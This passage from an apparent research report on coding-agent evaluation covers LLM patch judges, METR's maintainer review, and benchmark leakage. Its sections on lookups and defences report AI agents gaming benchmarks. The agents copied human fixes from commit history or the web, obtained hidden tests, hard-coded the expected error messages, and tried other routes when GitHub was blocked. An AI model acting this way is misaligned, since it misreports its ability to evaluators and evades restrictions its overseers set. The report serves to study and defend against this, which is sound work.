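Writing tests for every pair of patches is slow, and setting up an old project so that it runs can be slower still. A language model that could judge equivalence by reading would avoid both. Ugare and Chandra, who work at Meta, gave two Claude models the 200 patches from their difflib experiment, together with the human fixes and the developers' tests. The models had to predict whether each patch would get the same test results as the human fix, without running the project's code:

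| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, from the issue and the two patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One answer, with the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| An agent that explores the project | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| The same agent with a structured argument | 91.5% | 93.0% |

For the structured argument, the agent had to fill in a template, stating what each patch changes and tracing every relevant test through the code with each patch in place before giving a verdict. This took about twice as many steps as exploring the project freely.

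The extra work helped with the task django-13670, which concerns two-digit years for dates before the year 1000. One patch contained this line:

```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
```

The Django patch calls `format` on the year and keeps the last two digits. Python's built-in `format` would turn the year 476 into `0476`, giving 76 as required, and a model that reasoned freely concluded that the patch was equivalent to one that worked. But the Django file defines its own `format`, which expects a date, not a number, so the call causes an error. The model found this error when the structured method required it to look up the function.

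Most of the remaining mistakes came from incomplete checking. The models assumed what a function did without following it to the end, or guessed how an outside library behaved from its function names. Sometimes they noticed a real difference and wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests. On a harder set of 170 pairs, chosen so that similar-looking patches often had different results, the template raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%. In about half of its 19 remaining errors, the model had missed a difference between the patches.

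These percentages measure agreement with the tests. If a wrong patch passes because the tests are weak, a judge that labels it equivalent to the human fix is scored as correct. Replacing test runs with such a judge could save money in training, but the judge would reproduce the tests' false passes and false fails and add its own errors.

The way code is written can also affect a model's verdict. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which models judged a correct function and then a rewritten version that did the same thing. The best model's verdict on whether the code was correct changed in 21% of the Java cases and 36% of the Python ones. The experiment used single functions and older models, so current models may be more consistent.

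Running the code can show when a judge has wrongly reported a difference between two patches. Kachroo and colleagues, at Amazon's cloud division, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for inputs on which an agent's patch and the human fix might behave differently. For each input, one instance of the model predicted what the agent's patch would do, and another independently predicted what the human fix would do. If the predictions differed, the researchers ran both patches to check whether their behavior actually differed.

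The researchers applied this method to 331 patches that had passed Verified's tests, all written by one agent using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The method flagged 109, and running the code confirmed a difference in 94, or 28.4% of all the patches. Fourteen flags were false alarms because other code cancelled out the difference, the program could never reach it, or users could not observe it. One case remained unclear. The researchers did not run the patches that the method had classified as equivalent, so the real share is probably higher.

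The 28.4% is close to PatchDiff's 29.6%, although the patches came from different agents and models. Both figures count differences, not errors. Kachroo and colleagues did not judge how many of the 94 patches failed to fix the bug.

They also found that the answer key for such judgements can be wrong. EquiBench, a benchmark for judging whether two programs are equivalent, labels each pair. Running the programs in 1,200 pairs contradicted 216 of the labels (18%). In one pair labelled equivalent, both programs add up the digits after the decimal point in a division. For the first 16 digits of 10 / 3, one program gets the exact answer, 16 × 3 = 48. The other uses Python's rounded decimal, which ends in a 5, and gets 50. A model that correctly called these programs different would have been marked wrong.

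### The human fix as a standard

All these comparisons use the human fix as the reference, but that fix can itself be wrong. In the task sympy-23262, a SymPy function writes Python code for a tuple, a fixed list of values in round brackets. The function left out the comma that Python requires in a tuple with one value, as in `(1,)`. The developer's fix ends every tuple with a comma and a bracket, which works for one or more values but turns an empty tuple into `(,)`, which is not valid Python. An agent's patch left empty tuples unchanged. PatchDiff flagged the agent's patch as different, but its output on this input was correct, and the difference came from a new bug in the developer's fix.

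In cases like this, comparing both patches with the base commit can help show which one is wrong. Before the fix, SymPy correctly wrote an empty tuple as `()`, so the human patch introduced that error. In sympy-22714, the old program correctly rejected imaginary points, so the error came from the agent's patch. If the old program already handled an input correctly and the issue doesn't ask for a change, the patch that alters the result is more likely to be wrong. The comparison doesn't help with inputs that the old program also got wrong.

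A human fix may also do more than repair the reported bug. The tests in the SymPy change, for example, cover composite moduli, which are not in the issue. Of the four differing patches that Wang and colleagues judged correct, two differed because the developer had made changes unrelated to solving the issue. An agent's patch without such changes would look incomplete at every level of comparison.

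Other differences come from choices that developers made but did not record in the issue, sometimes after a discussion elsewhere. In matplotlib-25311, a user reports a crash when saving a figure to a file. An agent fixed the crash by dropping the figure's link to its canvas, the surface it is drawn on, so the link is empty when the figure is loaded again. The human fix keeps the canvas available. The user asked only for saving to work, and the reviewers could not tell whether a fix also had to keep the canvas available.

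Using the human fix as the standard can reverse the result of a comparison between agents and developers. Goel and colleagues found that 33% of all the developers' code blocks were not needed to pass the task's tests. (The average of 14% per patch is lower because it gives short patches as much weight as long ones.) They then counted a block as needed if it reproduced the behaviour of the human fix, whether or not a test checked that behaviour, and only 3% of the developers' blocks were unneeded. With this change, agents went from 2.3 percentage points better than developers at avoiding unneeded code to 4.5 points worse. Much of this reversal follows from the definition, since a developer's patch always reproduces its own behaviour.

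An evaluator can instead ask the project's maintainers whether they would merge the patch, as in METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

### Reading the tests and the diff together

Neither a test result nor a resemblance to the human fix is enough to settle whether a patch is correct, but together they suggest what to check next:

| Tests | Compared with the human fix | Possible explanations | What to check |
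|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Identical or nearly so | The bug has one obvious fix; the agent copied or remembered the human fix; a small mistake slipped past the tests | How many sensible ways there are to write the fix, and where the agent got its version |
| Pass | Same functions, different code | A valid alternative; a fix that misses some inputs; a shortcut written for the tested cases | Whether the patches behave alike on new inputs, and what the issue requires where they don't |
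| Pass | Other functions, or a much larger change | A repair at another point in the program; a workaround that hides the symptom; added tests, documentation or features | The project's full test suite, and the code changes without the added tests and documentation |
| Fail | Identical or nearly so | A small but real mistake; a flaky test; a fault in the environment | Whether the human fix passes in the same environment |
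| Fail | Same functions, different code | An incomplete fix; a correct fix that uses a different name or error message | Whether the issue specifies what the failed test checks |
| Fail | Other functions, or a much larger change | A misunderstanding of the bug; new breakage; a valid repair that the tests cannot recognise | Whether the reported problem is gone, and which older tests now fail |

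## What project maintainers say about passing patches

Passing the tests is not enough to get a change into an open-source project. A maintainer, one of the developers who run the project, reads the change first and may ask for a better version. Here is another fix for the page-count bug:

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    pages = 0
    while pages * per_page < items:
        pages += 1
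    return pages
```

The patch gives the same answers as the human fix, so it passes any test that checks only the answers. But it counts the pages one by one in a loop when one line of arithmetic would do, and the loop is slow for a search with millions of results. Many maintainers would send it back, so maintainer approval is a stricter standard than passing the tests.

### How METR ran the review

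METR applied this standard to SWE-bench Verified in March 2026. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest, reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches were written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The per-model counts of patches that had passed the tests add up to 265. The other 31 are probably the failed patches that METR used for a separate check.

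The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to the right date. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR asked them to review as they normally would, but not to object to missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones.

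The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, chosen at random. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. This matters because some maintainers distrust anything that looks generated. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) looked at why maintainers flag or close such contributions. Maintainers usually gave no reason, and the reasons they did give ranged from failed builds to a feeling that the code looked AI-generated.

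Merge rates from ordinary projects are hard to interpret for the same reason. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of fixes for slow code, projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the human ones. Those rates alone don't show how much of the difference came from the code. A merge also doesn't prove that a fix works. Of 30 merged fixes the researchers measured, 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

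METR concedes that its reviewers may sometimes have guessed whether a patch came from a human or an AI, either from patterns typical of AI code or because they remembered the human fix. A maintainer who recognised a fix that the project had already merged would be more likely to accept it, which would make the agents look worse by comparison.

### Adjusting for the human fixes

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human fixes, although their projects had merged all of them. But they rated the average human fix as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and about 85% of the fixes as at least 80% of the way. METR takes this as a sign that the last details depend partly on personal judgement. Some projects may also have become stricter since they merged the fixes.

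A perfect agent could therefore expect to score only about 68% with these reviewers. To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

$$\text{adjusted rate}=\frac{\text{share of tasks with an accepted patch}}{0.68}$$

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human fix passes the tests.

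This calculation applies the earlier correction for grading errors to maintainers instead of tests. Maintainers reject 32% of acceptable patches (*b* = 0.32), and the calculation assumes that they never accept an unacceptable one (*a* = 0). If they accepted 10% of unacceptable patches, the true rate in the example would be 0.24 / 0.58, or 41%. The 68% acceptance rate for acceptable patches is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 81%. METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty.

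### The gap between tests and maintainers

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers accepted its patch on 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

Maintainers accepted about 39% of the passing patches, compared with 68% of the human fixes. METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, even allowing for noise in the reviews. With that allowance, the averages give a slightly lower figure, about 42%. The small sample of human fixes can't account for the whole gap in acceptance rates, which would still be about 16 points if the human rate were 55%.

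The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the variation between projects may reflect how strict those two people were.

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. These estimates are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover too narrow a range of lengths to estimate the 50% point precisely.

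The evidence about progress over time is much weaker. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which had not been the best model at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn the trend went the other way.

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further and argued that acceptance had not improved since early 2025. The blog fitted three patterns to the acceptance rates and tested how well each predicted the acceptance rate of a model left out of the fit. A flat line did best, with a squared error of 0.0100, against 0.0129 for a steady rise. With only five models, this small difference is weak evidence that progress had stopped, but it does show that the data give little support for a steady rise.

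### Why maintainers rejected patches

METR sorted the rejections mainly by three reasons:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't properly fix the issue, or has bugs of its own. The `round` version of `page_count` would belong here.
- **Breaking other code:** the patch damages something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is wordy, say, or ignores the project's conventions. The version with the loop would belong here.

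A passing patch that breaks other code or fails to fix the bug is a false pass. A patch with poor code quality may still work correctly, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure how often the tests accept wrong fixes. Wang and colleagues estimated that wrong patches inflated their three agents' scores by about six points. If the inflation was similar for METR's models, most of the gap came from working code that maintainers would not merge as written.

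Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was hardly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many tasks where the earlier model had failed the tests, the only problem was now poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models. Models can therefore improve while their acceptance rate stays flat, since a working patch in poor style is closer to being merged than one that fails the tests.

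### What the study leaves open

The agents had one chance to submit a patch. Human developers usually revise their work after getting comments, and the human fixes in the study were the finished versions. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write mergeable code, and it expects that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The study counts a patch as rejected even if the maintainer only asks for a clearer variable name, which an agent might fix in a minute.

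The reviews also differed from everyday ones. The issues were old, and the maintainers had no continuous integration (the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on each pull request), though they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. Some conditions favoured the agents, because METR removed leftover debugging files from their patches and told reviewers to overlook missing tests.

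All the patches came from one agent program, and no model was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Verified scores have since risen to about 95%, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with the models that achieved those scores. METR's *Notes*, a list of its smaller research updates, included no follow-up as of mid-November 2026.

FrontierCode comes closest to maintainer review, although maintainers set the standard in advance and do not read each patch (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). For every task, they list criteria and mark some as blockers, which a patch must meet before they would merge it. Tests check whatever a program can decide, and a language model judges matters such as readability. An agent's own tests must fail on the unfixed code, to show that they detect the problem.

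In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text, but if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

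In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. So 2026 models still often miss standards that maintainers have written down. These scores are not merge rates, because they include partial credit for style and similar points, and the tasks are much harder than those in Verified. The standard can also be higher than the one the projects applied, since in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because the reviewers had found faults in the original.

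### Why METR and OpenAI seem to disagree

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches from 27 tasks, and they accepted a patch for only one task (3.7%). Correcting for that rate barely changed the results. Yet OpenAI's audit had found serious flaws, mostly tests that were too strict, in 59.4% of the Verified tasks it examined.

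But OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and the flawed ones make up only 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated the share at between 5% and 10%. The models METR tested also failed many fair tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed about two thirds of the 95 tasks. If 16% of the 95 were flawed and it failed them all, flaws would still explain only about a quarter of its failures.

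The two checks also measured different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a valid solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular failed patch was good enough to merge. Even when a task has an unfair test, the failed patch may be wrong for another reason, or it may work but be badly written. Maintainers accepted only 39% of the patches that passed the tests, so they would presumably also reject many working patches that had failed the tests. One acceptance could therefore mean that two or three of the failed patches worked.

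The sample is also very small. Even if METR had drawn the 27 tasks at random, one in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and METR did not deliberately randomise them. The patches came from a pilot and a later check. The result suggests that strict tests did not cause METR's gap, but it can't show that Verified's tests were fair.

### METR's earlier comparison

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had already compared test results with a review of the code. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. On average, 38% of its attempts passed the developers' tests. METR's own staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and found none that was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests:

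| Problem found in review | Passed the tests (4 patches) | Failed the tests (11 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other code quality | 50% | 64% |

Problems other than those with core functionality were about as common in passing patches as in failing ones, though four patches are too few to support a firm conclusion. In one task, the agent had to write a function that splits text without breaking an emoji in two. Its code passed all 26 tests and did the same job as the developer's. But it repeated work that an existing library function could do, added needless checks, and lacked adequate tests and documentation.

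METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make that patch mergeable, and an average of 26 minutes for the four patches that had passed. The original developers spent an average of 1.3 hours per task. By these rough estimates, the agent's work could still have saved time.

The two studies differ too much for their acceptance rates, 0% of passing patches in 2025 and 39% in 2026, to show progress. The human changes in the earlier study averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later one. The earlier reviewers were not maintainers of the projects, and they had no human baseline. They also counted missing tests against a patch, while the later reviewers ignored missing tests. Even with a true acceptance rate of 39%, reviewers would reject four out of four patches about 14% of the time. METR also had to discard several runs from the earlier study because the agent had found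 the human fix on GitHub.

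## Fixes looked up during the run

An agent that finds the human fix can copy it and pass the tests without working out what was wrong. Replayed bug fixes are especially open to this, because developers have already solved the problem and their solution is usually still available. An agent may find it in several places:

- **Later commits in the repository.** Evaluators often copy a project with its complete history and then set the files back to the base commit. The later commits stay in storage. In the search-page example, the agent would see the faulty formula in the current file and could read the corrected one in a commit from the following week. Deleting the branch (a named line of development) that contains the fix may not help, because Git, the software that stores the history, keeps the commits until a later cleanup.
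- **The public web.** GitHub displays the merged pull request with its diff, and the corrected file. Other hosting sites and web archives may have copies.
- **A newer release of the package.** Developers install libraries from package registries, which are public catalogues of released software. A release published after the fix normally contains it, and an agent that can install libraries can often download that release too.

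Looking things up is a normal part of programming, so an agent that does it may not have broken any rule. NIST, the US standards agency, argued in November 2025 that looking up a fix weakens the measurement even if it breaks no rule. An evaluator testing whether an agent can repair bugs may learn only that it can find existing fixes. Comparisons also become unfair to models that do the task as intended.

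### How the problem came to light

In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified noticed agents searching the project history for later versions of the code. The benchmark's maintainers already had code to hide those versions, but it missed some of them. The fault had gone unnoticed partly because older models seldom exploited it.

Such lookups still seemed rare. NIST reviewed its own logs for Verified and found that in at least 0.1% of them, an agent had succeeded by consulting newer code on GitHub or installing a newer release. NIST allowed internet access at the time so that agents could install the libraries they needed.

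*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, May 2026) describes a much larger effect at Poolside. Over one weekend, a training run raised the Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-Bench Pro by 20%, to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models, but its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. The team found that the task images, the saved containers in which the agent starts work, still held the projects' later commits. In one Ansible task, the agent searched the whole commit history for a function's name, picked out a promising commit and read its full diff.

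Poolside was using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. If the reward depends only on the tests, a copied fix gets the same reward as an original one, and training can make copying more common.

Removing the later commits did not end the lookups. Agents tried to find the projects on GitHub, and when Poolside blocked GitHub, they searched web archives, the hosting site Bitbucket and package registries. Many of these attempts failed. One agent tried to download an old release of the astronomy library astropy to see how a function had looked before recent changes. If a bug is new, an older release may contain code that still works.

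Users reported the leak in Pro's history in 2025, months before Poolside came across it. Adams and colleagues also found later commits in Multi-SWE-bench, another collection of replayed bug fixes. They worked with Scale AI and others to repair the affected benchmarks.

### Cursor's audit

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, had a language model read 731 trajectories from SWE-Bench Pro to measure how common lookups had become. Jain describes the audit in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. (Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended work.) MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by an AI safety institute, dates the audit to June 2026.

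The trajectories came from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, Max. The auditing model was given the task description and the full trajectory, but not whether the attempt had passed. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as ones where the agent had retrieved the known answer.

In 57% of all trajectories, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. Cursor used images made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later commits.

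Agents sometimes inferred from their environment that a fix existed. One task, from SWE-bench Multilingual, concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data files. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the system's installed copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and started looking for the solution. Another agent found a website with a copy of the benchmark, including the hidden tests and the human fix. A third agent obtained the hidden tests and wrote the exact error message they required into its code.

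Cursor then reran the benchmarks in a sealed harness that removed the project's history and blocked most internet access. On Pro, Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor has an interest in casting doubt on public benchmarks, since it promotes its own CursorBench, built from non-public code. But Composer's score fell the most of any in the study, and Jain writes that Cursor does not treat the model's standard Pro score as reliable.

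The losses on Multilingual were smaller, but they changed the comparison between models:

| Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Sealed harness | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.13 |
| Opus 4.8, low | 79.51% | 74.36% | 5.15 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.33 |
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.40 |
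| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.55 |

Opus 4.8 Max beats Opus 4.6 Max by 14.8 points in the standard harness but only 6.0 in the sealed one, so about 60% of the apparent progress between the two models disappears. Raising Opus 4.8's effort setting from low to max adds 11.7 points to its score in the standard harness and 7.7 in the sealed one. In the sealed harness, Composer 2.5 drops from ninth to last among the 18 configurations Cursor tested.

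### How many points the lookups were worth

If 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes on Pro used a retrieved fix, those successes account for

$$0.63\times 87.1\approx 54.9$$

points of its score. Yet the sealed harness lowered the score by only 14.1 points. The agent could probably have solved most of the tasks whose fixes it looked up.

To put a number on this, divide the tasks by what happened in the standard harness:

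| Result in the standard harness | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed with a retrieved fix | 54.9% |
| Passed without one | 32.2% |
| Failed | 12.9% |

If sealing the harness affected only the tasks with retrieved fixes, the 14.1 lost points would all come from the 54.9 points those tasks contributed. The agent would then have solved the tasks behind the other 40.8 points by itself, or 74% of the tasks for which it had looked up a fix.

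That assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, because an agent can fail a task on one attempt and pass it on the next. But even if the agent had solved every task in the other two groups, those tasks would account for only 45.1 of the 73.0 points it scored in the sealed harness. At least 27.9 points must have come from tasks whose fixes it had previously looked up, which means it solved at least 51% of those tasks. This minimum depends on the auditing model's verdicts, for which Jain gives no error rate, and on the sealed harness having blocked every lookup. The agent may also have remembered some of the fixes from training rather than working them out.

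A sealed harness could also lower scores by cutting off legitimate help, such as documentation. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, three times per task, after removing the later commits. They varied whether the agents had internet access and whether the prompt told them to work out their own solution. When agents had that instruction, cutting off the internet lowered two models' scores by 0.3 points and raised the third's by 2.1. Legitimate web access therefore seems to matter little on these tasks.

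Without the instruction, the results resemble Cursor's:

| Model | Passed with the help of a shortcut | Score with internet | Score without internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.7% | 80.6% | 71.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 63.9% | 87.7% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 72.1% | 89.6% | 76.9% |

The shortcut figures are shares of all attempts made with internet access, and they include code rebuilt from memory. Shortcuts contributed to 72 of Qwen's 90 points, but cutting off the internet lowered its score by only about 13 points. Without internet, 26% of its attempts still passed with the help of a shortcut. When Ludwig and colleagues cut off the internet and also gave the instruction, that share fell to 6.6%, but Qwen still scored 79.0%. So Qwen could pass most of the tasks with hardly any detectable shortcuts, which supports the reading of Cursor's figures.

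Even when an agent could have written the fix it looked up, the passing patch gives no evidence that it could. The evaluator has to run the task again in a sealed harness to find out.

### Why two tests of Opus 4.6 disagree

Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on Pro when Cursor sealed the harness. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* that cleaning the history alone lowered the same model's score by 6.87 points.

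Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon's cloud division, compared Pro's official images with copies that had the same files but no later commits. They ran every task five times and kept the internet off throughout. They also counted the tasks in which a successful agent had displayed the exact commit containing the human fix:

| Model | Displayed the fix and passed | Official images | Cleaned history | Loss in points |
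|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 4.67% | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4.32% | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.33% | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0% | 58.57% | 57.45% | 1.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.65% | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.88 |

The other eight models' scores changed by less than a point. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain the smaller differences. The figures in the first column are minimums, because an agent can also learn the fix from a neighbouring commit or a comparison of branches. GPT-5.4 displayed the fix in more tasks than the drop in its score accounts for, which again suggests that it could have solved some of them without help.

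The difference in internet access between the two tests can't by itself explain why their results disagree. Agents in Cursor's standard harness could use both the web and the history, so sealing the harness should have lowered Opus 4.6's score more than cleaning the history alone.

The prompt is a likelier cause. The prompt that Gupta and colleagues used for Pro includes advice to explore the repository first and think thoroughly, which may lead the agent to look through the history. Jain notes that the size of Cursor's gaps depends on the prompt, and that lookup attempts increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

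Gupta and colleagues also tested the effect of the prompt by telling four Qwen models to inspect a file's history before editing it. On the official images, this raised Qwen3.6 27B's score from 51.4% to 66.8%. With the usual prompt and a cleaned history, it scored 49.7%. They did not test the new prompt with a cleaned history, so some of the gain could come from legitimate use of older commits. But they estimated that leaked fixes accounted for 23 points of the score under the new prompt, compared with 2.6 under the usual one. Given how much the prompt affected the score, a six-point disagreement between two laboratories is unsurprising.

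Cursor's sealed harness may also have let agents look up some fixes. It still allowed downloads from package registries, and a newer release of a Pro project could contain the fix. Any such lookups would raise the sealed score and make the gap look too small. Jain doesn't say how many runs the Pro scores come from. If Cursor ran each task once in each harness, chance could shift the gap by up to about five points.

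Nobody has run Opus 4.6 with the same prompt in both harnesses, so the cause is uncertain. The loss from sealing evidently depends on the prompt and the agent software as well as the model. If one laboratory finds a small gap for a model, another therefore can't assume that the model is free of the problem.

Both groups found larger losses in newer models. Jain's measured losses rise from Opus 4.6 to 4.8, and Gupta and colleagues' rise from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 and from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, although Jain found a smaller increase among GPT models. But a model doesn't need high ability to show a large loss. Qwen3-Coder Next, a weaker model, lost 14.4 points when Gupta and colleagues cleaned the history, even with the usual prompt. Its score after the cleaning, 43.4%, is close to the 44.3% its developers published.

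### Defences and what they cost

The simplest way to clean a project's history is to replace it. Cursor's sealed harness deletes the history before the agent starts, creates a new repository with a single commit, and restores the original only for grading. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety does much the same but moves the original history to a hidden folder in the container, where an agent that searched the whole disk might find it.

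A single-commit repository also removes the old history, which developers use to learn when and why a line changed. Gupta and colleagues therefore kept everything up to the base commit and removed only what came later. This is closer to real work but easier to get wrong. SWE-bench Multilingual removed other branches but left release tags, which can still lead to the fix. SWE-PolyBench's published images are clean, but Adams and colleagues found that building new ones from its code would bring the leak back. SWE-bench's maintainers also had to do more cleaning in early 2026, after their original repair.

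Pujun Zheng and colleagues address such leaks in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), which is separate from Scale AI's own revision of Pro. They remove leftover Git data, hidden tests and revealing metadata, according to Gui's *Coding or Cheating?* (2026).

Blocking particular commands takes less work but protects less. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) disabled two commands for reading the Git history and left the network on so that agents could install packages. Agents could still read the history with other Git commands, and they could still reach the web. MIRI reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

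Network restrictions involve a similar trade-off. CAIS blocks five GitHub addresses, leaving the rest of the web available, and warns that its countermeasures may be incomplete. Cursor blocks everything except an approved list of package registries. Gupta and colleagues turned the internet off for their SWE-bench runs. This also prevents agents from getting the fix from newer releases, but the images must already contain everything a task needs.

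Adams and colleagues found even blocking GitHub awkward, because their software needed the site to set up agents and run the grading. Agents can also have good reasons to visit it, such as reading the source code of a library the project uses. The researchers also consider web search an important skill for an agent. Removing it gives a cleaner measure of bug fixing, but makes the test less like how people use the agent.

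Sealing the environment blocks lookups, but agents still try them. Gui found such attempts in nearly every model tested, mostly on the hardest tasks. Clear instructions can reduce them. Ludwig and colleagues told agents to use only the repository they had been given, and ruled out upstream code, later commits, remembered solutions and local caches. With internet access, the share of runs in which an agent tried a shortcut fell from 61–90% to 10–14%. The instructed agents scored within about two points of agents that had neither internet access nor the instruction.

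Adams and colleagues had less success with a one-sentence warning against copying solutions from the web or the project's history. They tested it on a version of their model that was especially prone to lookups, which became less frequent but did not stop. They still favour such a rule, because an evaluator can fairly penalise an agent for cheating once the prompt defines cheating. Ludwig and colleagues recommend using an instruction in addition to a sealed environment, because it works only if the model obeys it.

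A benchmark built from private code has no public copy of the fix, so agents can keep their usual tools. Jain makes this argument for CursorBench, though outsiders can't check results on private code. The fix can still leak from a company's own copy. In the benchmark Superconductor built from its own pull requests, agents used GitHub's command-line program to search for the original change. Superconductor lists 12 such runs, ten by Grok 4.5 and two by Composer 2.5. It now removes everything later than the base commit before an agent starts.

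Tasks written from scratch, like DeepSWE's, have no earlier fix to leak. When Ludwig and colleagues ran agents on them with internet access and without the special instruction, the agents still tried shortcuts in 55% to 89% of attempts. But only 3% to 8% of the attempts passed with the help of a shortcut, compared with 36% to 72% on Multilingual.

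## Fixes remembered from training

Contamination is the presence of a task or its human fix in a model's training data. Deleting the project's history and cutting off the internet don't stop a model from using a fix it remembers. Looking up a fix leaves a command in the log, but an agent that remembers the fix can open the right file and write the right lines, as a skilled programmer would, so its trajectory may show nothing unusual.

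Fixes get into training data through ordinary code collection. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that model developers prefer recent copies of software projects, so that models learn current functions and not outdated ones. A recent copy contains every earlier fix that nobody has since rewritten. In the search-page example, a model trained on a later copy of the site would have seen the corrected formula, with no sign that it was a bug fix. Training data may also include the issue, the pull request, the release notes and copies of the benchmark.

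### OpenAI's memory probe

OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In February 2026 it published the results of an automatic test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The procedure was the same for every Verified task:

1. GPT-5 receives the task's ID, description, human fix and tests. The model under test learns only what GPT-5 tells it.
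2. Over 15 turns, GPT-5 tries to draw out details of the task. It can change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the reply, and it adapts to earlier answers.
3. After each turn, a judge model grades how much new task-specific detail came back and rates the contamination on a scale from none to strong.
4. For each strong case, a second judge checks that GPT-5 did not give too much away.

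OpenAI's staff then read the strong examples they published. All three models had reproduced the human fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks.

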